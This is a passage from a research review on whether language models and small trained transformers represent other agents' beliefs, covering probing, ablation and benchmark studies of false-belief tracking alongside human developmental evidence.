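It is harder to say when the model infers that Bob, who can see Carla, also knows about the coffee, because the payload of the visibility lookback is still unidentified. That payload could be a finished conclusion about Bob or only a reference to Carla.

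### Fading over distance

Steele and colleagues tested more directly whether a model keeps a value active. Their texts describe two objects, such as a cup and a bowl, give each one a real colour and a different colour in a painting, and then mention one of the objects again. If the model has the cup's colours active at the second mention of "cup", a probe there should read them much better than the bowl's colours.

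Accuracy for the cup's own colours was only 0.07 higher than for the bowl's on Qwen2.5-3B, and 0.09 higher on Pythia-2.8B. This advantage shrank to about zero within roughly 16 sentences of filler. In texts with a single object, the colours stayed readable after filler, so it is mainly the link between colour and object that fades.

The models can still use these links. With two objects in two contexts, Qwen2.5-3B retrieved the right colour 85% of the time and Pythia 45%, compared with 25% for guessing. Larger models, including GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude and Gemini, made no errors with eight objects and 16 colours. Steele and colleagues conclude that a model re-reads a value from its source when it needs it, instead of holding it in a persistent store.

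This seems the natural reading, but the evidence for it comes from paintings. The companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, makes the same claim about beliefs, but the fading experiment didn't include any. The probed models are also poor candidates for testing whether a belief persists. In the companion paper's test of what Carol thinks after seeing only one of two painters, Qwen2.5-3B scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on which painter went first. Seven-billion-parameter models solved the task in either order, but nobody has reported the fading test on them.

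### Boxes whose contents change

Other researchers have studied the same question for objects that move. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts that list the contents of seven boxes, describe objects being added, removed or moved, and end with an unfinished sentence about one box. They trained two kinds of probe on activations at the last word. The first predicted which box, if any, held a given object. On CodeLlama-13B, its accuracy stayed below 30% for objects mentioned in the text, against about 12% for guessing. The second predicted only whether the object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence, and its accuracy reached nearly 90%, against 50% for guessing.

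Tang and colleagues tried to decode each box's updated contents from the phrases that describe the changes, since the model might store them where the text last mentioned the box rather than keep the contents of all seven boxes at a single word. They couldn't decode the contents there either, and they conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once it is clear which box matters.

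Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied swaps, which makes their texts closer to Noor's story. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and an instruction then swaps the items in R and S. A model might update its record of every box straight away, which Oh and Demberg compare to mental simulation in people. Or it might leave the original record alone and redirect the question. If the boxes have the numbers 0, 1 and 2, a swap of boxes i and j redirects a question about box k to

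ρ(k) = j if k = i;  i if k = j;  k otherwise

When asked about Box R (number 0), the model then gets number 1 and uses it to retrieve "sock" from the sentence that first mentioned it.

Experiments on four Gemma and Llama models favoured redirection. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the answer, bypassing the swap sentence. Copying activations at the final colon also changed answers more than copying them at the end of the swap sentence, so most of the computation seems to happen after the question appears.

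These results weaken the case that language models keep a running model of the story. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) weakens it further by noting that most of the accuracy in the early probing work on beakers and text adventures came from trivial cases. But tracking what is in a box doesn't require tracking anyone's point of view. A model could wait until the question to work out what the boxes contain and still keep track of who is mistaken as it reads, though it would be odd to maintain the harder record and not the easier one.

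### Present in the activations but not ready for use

Even if a probe found Noor's belief in the middle of a story, the belief might not be in a form the model can act on. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, showed this for tasks that a model picks up from examples, such as giving the opposite of a word. They trained a classifier to tell from the activations which of 14 tasks the examples demonstrated, and it was almost perfectly accurate at nearly all the formatting words and symbols they checked. When they copied the activations into a prompt without examples, the model performed the task well if the activations came from the colon just before the answer, but hardly at all if they came from most other positions.

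When a prompt combined several different tasks, the activations at that colon supported only the first. Representations of the other tasks appeared later, at the commas before their answers. Li and colleagues copied one position at one layer at a time, so they could have missed a representation spread over several positions or layers. But Steele and colleagues point out that the pattern matches the fading colours. It means a mid-story probe would also need an intervention.

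Training could, but need not, teach a model to prepare a belief in advance. Later words draw on the activations at earlier ones, so useful preparation improves later predictions. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this pre-caching and found little of it in small models such as GPT-2, but more in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined how well activations in Gemma 2 predict words up to five tokens ahead. Features that help with the current word contributed more to these predictions than pre-cached features did. Neither study covers beliefs that matter a page later.

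### People who speak and people the text only mentions

The best evidence on characters nobody asks about concerns their emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One experiment used 16 texts in which two people have different emotions, each followed by a sentence that refers to both people. When the word "her" referred back to a calm friend, activity along the direction for calm was weak in the early layers and rose in the later ones. Activity along the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low.

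So a mention can be enough to bring back what the model has stored about someone, even when nobody asks a question. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign that the model keeps a lasting state for each character between mentions. They searched for one by training a classifier on dialogues in which speakers hide their feelings or talk about something else. Its accuracy at identifying the emotion was 39% in the hardest condition and 71% to 83% in the others, compared with about 7% for guessing among the 15 emotions. But it barely responded to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that linear probes miss, or in the keys and values that attention uses to retrieve information.

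In a conversation between two people, the model's directions for the current speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's. Both sets stayed much the same when the speakers swapped roles or had generic names instead of "Human" and "Assistant", so the model seems to separate people by who is speaking now and not to use separate directions for each character.

This comparison applies only partly to silent characters, because the "other speaker" also has turns. Directions taken from third-person stories were closer to the current speaker's than to the other speaker's, which suggests that they encode whichever emotion matters for the next few words. Beliefs may be even less persistent, because a character's mood can affect the wording of almost any sentence, while Noor's mistake about the milk affects very few.

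### What remains untested

No published study seems to have checked whether a model tracks a character's false belief midway through a story when no question about that character follows. *Stories in Space* (2026) takes measurements after each sentence of a story, but it does so by prompting the model, and it measures the model's own view of concepts such as happiness.

Behavioural results in *SimpleToM* (2024) hint indirectly that models may not keep a character's belief active when nobody asks about it. In one of its stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up and walks to the cashier. The models could often say whether Mary knew about the mould but were worse at predicting what she would do. If her ignorance had been active all along, we might expect it to inform both answers. But the models could also have had the belief available and failed to infer her action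 from it.

### Do people track beliefs without being asked?

People might not keep other people's beliefs active either. In *Is belief reasoning automatic?*, Apperly, Riggs and colleagues (2006) showed adults scenes in which someone came to hold a false belief about an object's location, then asked unexpected questions. The adults took longer to answer about the person's belief than about the object's real location. The delay disappeared when they were told to track the belief, so it wasn't simply that belief questions are harder. Back and Apperly (2010) extended the method to true beliefs in *Two sources of evidence on the non-automaticity of true and false belief*.

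Cohen and German (2009) replied that timing matters. When they asked sooner after the events that revealed the belief, people without instructions no longer showed the delay. People may therefore work out the character's belief spontaneously and then lose track of it, much as the advantage for the cup's colours disappears when filler is added.

Ágnes Kovács and colleagues reported stronger evidence for spontaneous belief tracking in 2010. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes their experiment, in which a ball rolls behind a screen and then sometimes leaves while a Smurf who has been watching is away. Seven-month-old infants looked at an unexpected ball for less time if the Smurf wrongly believed it was there. Adults show a related effect in *Brain activity for spontaneous and explicit mentalizing in adults*, where they responded to the ball most slowly when neither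 they nor the onlooker expected it.

Thirteen later experiments on adults reproduced the original pattern but traced it to the timing of an attention check. Studies of where toddlers look have had similar problems. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, twice failed to find that two-year-olds look towards the place where a mistaken person will search. *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated* notes that this place was also the object's last location in the one condition that replicated reliably. The steering results on Mistral and DeepSeek had much the same problem, because a preference for the old state could look like belief tracking.

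The human evidence is thus too unsettled to set a standard that models fail to meet. People may also store a reference first and fetch the content later. *Spontaneous attribution of underspecified belief of social partners facilitates processing shared information* (Hegedüs and Király, 2022) tests a theory that people open an empty "belief file" for someone and fill it in when they learn what that person thinks.

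### An experiment that could decide it

To test the three possibilities, researchers could use a story in which Noor misses the swap and a coworker, Ben, sees it, followed by some filler about a delivery and a question about what Noor or Ben believes. The model would process the story normally, but the researchers would block attention from the question to parts of the text, as Prakash and colleagues did with the visibility sentences. The three possibilities predict different results.

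| The question can draw on | Belief carried along | Belief worked out early and left in place | Belief assembled at the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole text | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Only the sentence about who noticed | Correct | Correct | Guessing |
| Only the filler | Correct | Guessing | Guessing |

The share of the belief that survives in the filler would be

C = (a_filler − g) / (a_full − g)

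where a_filler is accuracy with only the filler available, a_full is accuracy with the whole text, and g is the accuracy of guessing. If these were 70%, 90% and 50%, C would be 0.5. The same measure for a question about what the pitcher really contains would show whether the model treats beliefs differently from facts. Given the results on boxes and paintings, C would probably be low for both.

Blocking attention may also disrupt the model, so the experiment should include a question about the delivery to check that the model can still answer from the filler alone. In some versions, Noor should also hear about the swap from a customer, to rule out the two-fact rule.

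Any question about Noor might prompt the model to work out the belief, so a second measure should avoid asking. It can use probabilities instead of reaction times, since a transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token. After the filler, the researchers would compare how likely the model is to continue "The pitcher contains" with "oat milk" when Noor has missed the swap and when Noor has missed something irrelevant. A higher probability in the first case would suggest that Noor's belief was influencing the model's statement of fact. *Mechanist* reports errors of roughly this kind, in which another person's belief distorts a model's factual answer, and compares them to the interference psychologists study in people.

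## How reliable is the tracking across models, wordings and characters?

Most of the experiments on lookbacks, slots and routers used texts that the model already answered correctly. They show how tracking works when it succeeds, but they don't measure how often it succeeds or how much its success depends on the wording and on which character the question is about.

### The dispute of 2023

In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic false-belief tests about as often as young children, although nobody had trained them for it. He concluded that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning language. In response, Tomer Ullman made small changes that altered the tests' logic but kept their look, and scores fell sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cupboards with transparent doors,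 which would let Maxi see where the chocolate was when he came back. Critics also pointed out that the classic tests and their answers are common in training data, so the models might be remembering them.

A model that had memorised the tests should fail this way, but so might one with a real though fragile ability, as people do with trick questions.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, returned to the question with reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps before answering. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because the originals might be in the training data by now. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 all got full marks on ordinary Sally-Anne stories. On the 14 altered questions, Claude's scores average 71% with its thinking mode on and 50% with it off.

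Almost every model failed when the story was altered so that containers were transparent or objects were placed on something instead of in it. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. The flower is in plain view, so Adu should see it after coming home. Claude's response was that this is a classic false-belief task and that Adu would look on the chest.

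De Haan and colleagues suspect that the catch is hard to notice without picturing the scene. A simpler explanation is that Claude recognised the template and gave the usual answer, as Ullman's criticism would predict. The question is also slightly ambiguous, since Adu might head for the chest before noticing the flower. With only two questions per alteration, it is hard to conclude more.

They also argue that reasoning makes models use an existing ability more reliably rather than giving them a new one. In one of their examples, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without its thinking mode, Claude first answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. This is weak evidence, because asking "why?" after a wrong answer also hints that the answer is wrong, and Claude treated it as a hint in its reply.

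### Seeing false beliefs everywhere

Average scores can hide a preference for the object's original place. A better measure is how much the model's answers change with what the character saw:

D = a_misses + a_sees − 100

Here a_misses and a_sees are the percentages of correct answers when the character misses the move and when the character sees it. If every wrong answer names the other place, D is how many percentage points more often the model names the original place in the first case than in the second. It is 0 for a model whose answers don't depend on what the character sees, and 100 for one that always answers correctly.

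De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded version of the ToMi stories. The last column is calculated from those scores.

| Model | Character misses the move | Character sees it | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 36.5 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 46 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 28 |
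| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 29 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 28 |

In the three rows for o3-mini, the model went from missing over a third of the false beliefs to missing almost none as it reasoned more, but D stayed the same. The extra effort only moved its answers towards the original place, much as steering did to DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. More effort did help o1, raising D from 35.5 at the low setting to 46 at the high one.

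All the models in this comparison scored above 93% on BigToM, so a high score there is weak evidence of how they will do on differently worded stories. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work from 2026 in which accuracy on three other theory-of-mind benchmarks tended to fall as reasoning grew longer, and o3 and o4-mini did worse when pushed to reason more.

### Forty-one open models and 613 people

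The disputes about GPT models rested on a few systems whose training data are secret. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, instead tested 41 models with public weights, from five families. In one of their stories, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge either while David is out or while he watches. The text ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". They compared the probabilities of the two places:

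L = log p(garage) − log p(fridge)

A positive L counts as the answer "garage", which is correct only if David missed the move. Each of the 12 scenarios has 16 versions, which also vary the order in which the text mentions the two places.

In 14 of the 41 models, L depended reliably on what David had seen. The true number may be higher, because there were only 12 scenarios and the researchers corrected strictly for running 41 tests. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, and the best, versions of OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%. Of the 613 people who each completed one passage, about 82.7% were correct. These accuracies correspond to a D of roughly 13 for the average model, 49 for the best models and 65 for people.

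Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Seven larger models, tested separately, all responded to what David had seen, but the best of them, Llama 3 70B Instruct, scored only 73.4%. Asking instruction-tuned models a direct question, instead of giving them a sentence to complete, raised their average from 59.4% to 62%.

Trott and colleagues also checked whether a model's probabilities could fully account for people's answers. For every model, what David had seen still predicted people's answers after they controlled for those probabilities. They conclude that the statistics of language, as these models capture them, explain only part of how people track beliefs. They didn't test the strongest closed models, so this doesn't establish a limit on what learning from text can achieve.

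People don't outperform models on every task. Sohail and colleagues had people and models play the employee in a game where the employee chooses whether to work or shirk and the employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5's earnings did not differ significantly from people's. GPT-5 did better than people at rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication. But these games don't test whether a player can work out what a character in a story has missed.

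### The pull of "thinks"

Both people and models chose the original place more often after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David goes to get the wine from the". The wording doesn't change what David knows, so the difference is a bias. Writers tend to use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or wrong, since someone who watched the wine go into the fridge would normally know it was there. A model trained on text could learn that association without following the story.

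The human bias was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range, but people were more sensitive than any model to what David had seen. Trott and colleagues suggest that the bias is a habit of language that can be learned from text alone, while the sensitivity may require building a picture of the situation.

The experiments on value slots and routers often used "thinks" to ask about a belief, so a model could have leaned towards the non-actual colour partly because of the verb. The belief router also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", but these verbs have a similar effect, so those results don't rule out this explanation.

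### How the ability develops during training

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave the same stories to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They compared four Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with OLMo 2 models of 1, 7 and 13 billion. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens in total, and the OLMo 2 models on between 3.9 and 5 trillion.

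Neither a larger model nor more training data was enough alone. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite its 4 trillion tokens of training data. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved, and only towards the end of the main training stage. Their late improvement is better evidence for the role of data than the comparison with Pythia, because the two families also differ in other ways. Trott and colleagues found no separate effect of training volume, possibly because they looked for a single effect across models of all sizes.

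The ability also appeared well after simpler ones. Rivière and colleagues asked where the object was at the start and end of the story, and OLMo 2 13B generally learned to answer these questions earlier and better than questions about beliefs. They also cite Tom Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who found that the OLMo 2 models master grammar much earlier than reasoning about false beliefs.

Part of OLMo 2 13B's late improvement may be a change in bias. Near the end of training, the model suddenly got better at predicting where a mistaken David would go, but at the same points it got worse at saying what David thinks when he had seen the move. Both changes are shifts towards the original place. Bias can't explain all of the improvement, because a model that always favoured one place would score 50% overall, and this one reached 74.5%.

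The table shows how often OLMo 2 13B favoured the original place, averaged over the checkpoints.

| Last sentence | David misses the move | David sees it |
|---|---|---|
| "David thinks the wine is in the" | 67.5% | 49.7% |
| "David goes to get the wine from the" | 29.5% | 21.9% |

Changing the wording moved the answers by 28 to 38 percentage points, while changing what David had seen moved them by only 8 to 18. The averages include early checkpoints that had barely learned the task, so they understate what the finished model can do. At the end of the main training stage, the model predicted where a mistaken David would go slightly better than chance, and further training in following instructions improved this considerably. But the bias towards the original place after the word "thinks" persisted through all the later training.

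### A character who can't be wrong

Rivière and colleagues changed the name in the last sentence so that the model had to complete "Marta thinks the wine is in the". Marta moves the wine, so she always knows where it is, and the right answer is "fridge" in every version, whatever David saw.

OLMo 2 13B often favoured "garage", especially after "thinks" and when David had missed the move. In the statistical analysis, the verb shifted the base-2 log-odds of the original place by 3.19, which multiplied the odds by about nine. David's ignorance shifted them by 1.35, which multiplied the odds by about two and a half.

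The verb's effect could come from the same habit of language as before. The effect of David's ignorance is harder to explain that way, since it appears even when the wording of the last sentence is held fixed. If the model kept a separate perspective or a separate record for each character, what David saw should not affect its prediction of what Marta thinks. The leakage is therefore evidence against a strict version of either reading, at least in this model.

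It looks more like the model detects that someone in the story is mistaken and then gives the mistaken answer to any question about belief. A router that selects "what someone believes" would behave this way, and Steele and colleagues' texts did not rule out such a router.

The test may exaggerate the problem because only the name in the last sentence changes. The sentence before it still describes David coming home and wanting the wine, which could draw the model towards David's view. A fairer version would have the story follow Marta at that point. Nearly all the other models avoided the error after "thinks", but this isn't evidence that they track Marta better, because a model that usually names the object's real location will be right about Marta without tracking anyone.

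Leakage is not inevitable, either. Llama-3-70B-Instruct usually distinguished what Bob knew from what Carla knew in CausalToM, although those stories contain no conflicting beliefs.

On further questions, OLMo 2 13B could usually identify who had moved the object to its final location, but not who had put it in its original one. Asked who put the wine in the garage, it would tend to favour Marta over David. This remained true when the two questions had almost identical wording.

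That is odd for a model that can often identify what David thinks, because David's belief comes from having put the wine in the garage. A model that reconstructed the story from David's side should be able to recover this fact. The two-fact rule, "give the first place if someone missed the move", works without any record of who put the wine there. But the model might also store the link in a form that helps it get from David to the garage and not from the garage to David, so the result suggests that the model uses the two-fact rule but doesn't prove it.

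### A threshold between three and seven billion parameters?

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports a sharper divide between smaller and larger models in its test of what Carol thinks after seeing one of two painters. Three models of about three billion parameters failed. Qwen2.5-3B and Pythia-2.8B tended to answer with the last colour mentioned, and Pythia's accuracy halved when the painter Carol saw went first. Falcon3-3B was unreliable in either order. Three models of about seven billion parameters succeeded in both orders, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

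The random order of the painters keeps a model from succeeding by repeating the last colour. Every text also contains two colours, so copying a colour from the text isn't enough either. On the paper's questions about what one character thinks another believes, a three-billion-parameter model scored 94% when the text contained only one colour, but 28% when it contained two.

The threshold depends partly on how researchers prompt the model. After four worked examples, a three-billion-parameter model got 87% of the Carol questions right in either order, so it seems to have had the ability without showing it. Similar examples didn't help it distinguish a stated belief from reality, and it instead learned a strategy that depended on the order of the sentences.

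Size alone can't explain which models track beliefs, because Pythia-12B was at chance on the stories about David and Marta. A boundary at seven billion parameters probably applies only to recent models trained on plenty of data, and it could move as training improves.

Models track beliefs about beliefs less reliably. Asked what Anna thinks Ben thinks, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% and the instruction-tuned version 94%. But the base version reached about 99% when the prompt walked it through the two steps, so prompting explains much of the difference. Wording also matters for tuned models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on one kind of story and 57% to 65% on another, where it mostly guessed by position.

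### Attention heads that report beliefs

The attention heads in *Mechanist* seem to complicate this picture, because they work in a Pythia model with only a billion parameters. Mechanist is a system of AI agents that designs and runs its own experiments on language models. In one of its prompts, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles, when it is actually in New Jersey. The Pythia model then completes either "James thinks the final is held in" or "In reality, the final is held in".

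To find the heads that matter, the system measured how sensitive the right answer is to each of the model's weights:

F_i = (1/|D|) Σ (∂s/∂θ_i)²

Here, s is the log-probability of the right answer, θ_i is one weight, and the sum runs over the |D| examples in the dataset. Combining these values within each head gives a ranking of the heads. The system then set the output of the top heads to zero to test which abilities the model lost. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a small rise means little general damage.

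| Pythia-1B | What James thinks | What is really true | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 86% | 78% | 7.96 |
| Without one head in layer 4 | 34% | 71% | 8.05 |
| Without three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 100% | 21% | 8.23 |

Removing random heads had little effect. By training step 2,000 of 143,000, the model was already good at reporting James's belief. It learned more slowly to ignore that belief when asked about reality. Throughout training, removing the relevant heads did more harm as the ability grew.

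The ablations are convincing evidence that these heads affect the answers, but weaker evidence that the layer 4 head represents a belief. The prompt contains "Los Angeles" but not "New Jersey". The words "is held in" occur twice, so a head that finds the earlier occurrence and repeats what came next would give James's answer without any information about James. If this is how the head works, the other three heads suppress the copying when the question is about reality. Removing them should then make the model copy nearly every time, as it does in the last row of the table.

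Copying would also explain why this ability appears so early, even though belief tracking in the longer stories appeared late in OLMo 2 and never in Pythia. A prompt that mentioned both cities would be a good test. If the layer 4 head still mattered for James's belief but not for a second character's, there would be a much stronger case for calling it a belief head.

The heads can still be used to improve accuracy. A small classifier identified the type of question, and the system then amplified the matching heads. This added 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B, whereas a written hint in the prompt added at most 3.1.

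### Recent frontier models and beliefs in the first person

*Mechanist* also tested three closed models on multiple-choice questions, using only facts that the models already knew.

| Model | What is really true | What the person believes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 49.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.6% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 69.3% |

GPT-4o made no errors about Carol, so it would be surprising if GPT-5.4 couldn't repeat what a sentence had just said James believes. One difference is that the colour of Carol's cup can be learned only from the text, while the site of a World Cup final is a fact the model learned in training. Chatbots are also trained to give accurate information, so they may answer such a question with the truth instead of the character's belief. The paper describes these tests only briefly, and the low scores may have as much to do with the format as with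 belief tracking.

A similar conflict may explain a result that Mirac Suzgun and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They found that models handle a false belief better when the text attributes it to someone else ("James believes the final is in Los Angeles") than when the user states it in the first person ("I believe the final is in Los Angeles"). A chatbot that has learned to correct its users' mistakes could easily respond to the first-person version by saying where the final really is, even when the user only asked what they themselves believe.

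*Mechanist* gives one example of a model getting the user's own belief wrong. The user said they believed that hydrogen has atomic number 3, then asked what number they themselves believed it was. The model answered 1, hydrogen's actual atomic number, instead of 3. But the paper's scores for open models combine one first-person wording with two about other people, and it doesn't separate them for GPT-5.4 or the other closed models either. It therefore doesn't show whether newer models still do worse with the user's own beliefs.

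## Do transformers trained on interacting agents represent each agent separately?

What David had missed affected OLMo 2 13B's answers about what Marta thinks, so the model didn't fully separate the two characters. Still, there is a theoretical reason to expect separate representations. When several agents produce a text, each has a hidden state, such as a memory, that affects what it does next. A network that predicts the text would save a lot of space by tracking each agent's state separately. For five agents with three possible states each, it would need only 15 probabilities, rather than one for each of the 243 combinations of states.

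Researchers have tested this mainly with small transformers trained on artificial sequences, because they can then calculate exactly what an ideal reader would infer.

### Hidden states and belief states

A hidden Markov model is a random process whose state the reader can't see. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The belief state is the probability that an ideal reader who knows these rules would assign to each hidden state after seeing the tokens so far.

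*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. The hidden state is which of the three comes next, and the reader starts without knowing where in the cycle they are.

| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
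|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The general rule for updating the belief state η after token x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one.

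The last two rows of the table give the same prediction for the next digit but different ones for the digit after that. If the next digit is 0, the one after it must be 0 in the "0, 1" case and 1 in the "1, 0" case. Training only on next-token prediction can therefore lead a network to distinguish the two belief states before they give different predictions for the next digit.

To test whether transformers represent belief states, Shai and colleagues trained one on Mess3, a process with three hidden states whose belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the final residual stream recovered the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state went with which activation, the fractal disappeared.

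They also trained a transformer on a process with 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. R² is the share of variation that a fit accounts for, so 1 is perfect. This geometry appeared only when they combined the activations from all layers.

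### Agents in a feedback loop

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on sequences that combine five independent processes into one stream of tokens. A single belief state over every combination of the processes' hidden states would vary in 242 dimensions, while a separate belief state for each process would require only 10 in total. It took 11 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in the trained network's activations, so the network had apparently separated the processes, although nothing in the tokens marked them as separate.

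Those processes ignore one another, which agents in a conversation do not. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended the theory to agents that respond to each other. They describe each agent as a transducer, a small automaton that receives a token, emits a token and updates a hidden memory according to fixed probabilities:

T(y, r′ | x, r) = the probability that agent T emits y and moves to memory r′, having received x with memory r

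The other agent, U, receives y and replies with the next x, which goes back to T, and so on.

The reader's beliefs about the two agents can stay separate because the reader sees everything they exchange. U's memory affects T only through tokens that are already in view, so once the reader has taken these into account, knowing U's memory would reveal nothing more about T's. If the reader's beliefs about the agents are unrelated at the start, they remain so:

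p(r, s, x) = p(r) · p(s, x)

Here r is T's memory, s is U's memory, and x is U's latest action. The action belongs with U's memory because U chooses it one step before it appears in the sequence.

If |R| and |S| are the numbers of memory states and |X| is the number of actions U can take, the two ways of storing these beliefs need

D_joint = |R||S||X| − 1

D_factored = (|R| − 1) + (|S||X| − 1)

Each "− 1" appears because probabilities sum to one, so the last probability follows from the others. For two agents with three memory states each and three possible actions, the joint version needs 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 dimensions and the factored version needs 2 + 8 = 10.

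The difference in dimensions between joint and factored representations grows quickly with the number of agents. Ehrlich and colleagues tested up to five such agents passing messages around a ring. For N agents, a joint representation has 9ᴺ − 1 dimensions and a factored one has 8N. With five agents, that is 59,048 dimensions versus 40. Beliefs don't fill all of this space in practice, so the researchers counted how many dimensions captured 95% of the variation. With three or more agents, the trained networks came within one dimension of the count for factored beliefs. With five agents, joint beliefs would have needed about 11 times as many.

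### Reading and changing the belief about one agent

The main experiment used a four-layer transformer and two different agents. Each sequence had eight tokens, and each token recorded one action by each agent. Linear probes on the final layer recovered the belief states about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992.

For comparison, probes on the untrained network already reached at least 0.83 when Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the agents' roles. Even random weights preserve a lot of information about eight tokens, and a probe can use it. Training still cut the probes' remaining error by a factor of 40 to 280.

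High probe scores also can't show that the network stores its beliefs about each agent separately. If it stored a probability for every combination of the agents' states, a linear probe could still recover the belief about either agent by adding the right probabilities. The evidence for separate storage comes mainly from the counts of dimensions.

To test whether the network uses these beliefs, they changed the belief about one agent and left the other alone. They fitted a linear map E from beliefs about that agent to activations, took a different belief b′ from another sequence, and edited the activation h:

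h_new = h + E(b′ − b)

They then calculated what an ideal reader with this mixed pair of beliefs would predict next. The measure of success was how much of the distance to that target the edit covered:

share of gap closed = 1 − KL(edited prediction, target) / KL(original prediction, target)

The edits closed about 98% of the gap as measured by KL divergence, which is how far one set of probabilities is from another. Partial edits produced predictions close to those of an ideal reader with a belief partway between b and b′. This would be surprising if the network had only memorised a prediction for each sequence.

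The edits worked less well in loops containing a third type of automaton. Three of the four edits closed 69% to 90% of the gap, but the fourth moved the prediction 41% further from the target. The researchers don't know why. The directions that carry beliefs about different agents overlapped by 13% to 58% across the experiments, so the separation is only partial.

The researchers edited activations after the last layer, where the network only has to turn them into a prediction. So the patching also doesn't show that the network uses the same representation to update its beliefs from one token to the next.

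### Beliefs about an agent and an agent's beliefs

In these experiments, "belief" means the network's estimate of an agent's hidden memory, which is different from what it means in Noor's story. The agents themselves are random processes with a few states and have no beliefs.

Suppose a story leaves it unclear whether Noor saw the swap. An ideal reader might think it 70% likely that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk and 30% likely that Noor believes it contains almond milk. These probabilities describe the reader's uncertainty about what Noor believes. Noor may be completely certain about the milk in either case.

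Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) argue in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* that researchers must ask which system a network's internal state describes before asking whether it is a belief state. A network might model how the environment responds to actions, how an agent responds to observations, or the sequence the two produce together. These models can differ greatly. In one example, an ideal model of the environment needs infinitely many states, while ideal models of the agent and the joint sequence need only finitely many.

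To study an agent's beliefs in this way, researchers would need agents whose hidden memory is an estimate of something in the world. For instance, an agent might see only some of an object's moves and act on where it last saw the object. A network that predicted this agent well would need to represent a belief about the agent's belief, and researchers could check whether that representation matched what the agent had seen.

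### Any process can look like interacting agents

Finding a factored representation doesn't show that there are agents to represent. Ehrlich and colleagues prove a theorem they call feedback universality, which holds that some pair of transducers in a feedback loop can produce any joint process of two variables. The proof splits each step into two:

p(xₜ, yₜ | past) = p(yₜ | past) · p(xₜ | yₜ, past)

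One transducer chooses y based on everything that has happened so far, and the other chooses x after receiving y. Neither choice depends on the future, so automata with enough memory can make both choices.

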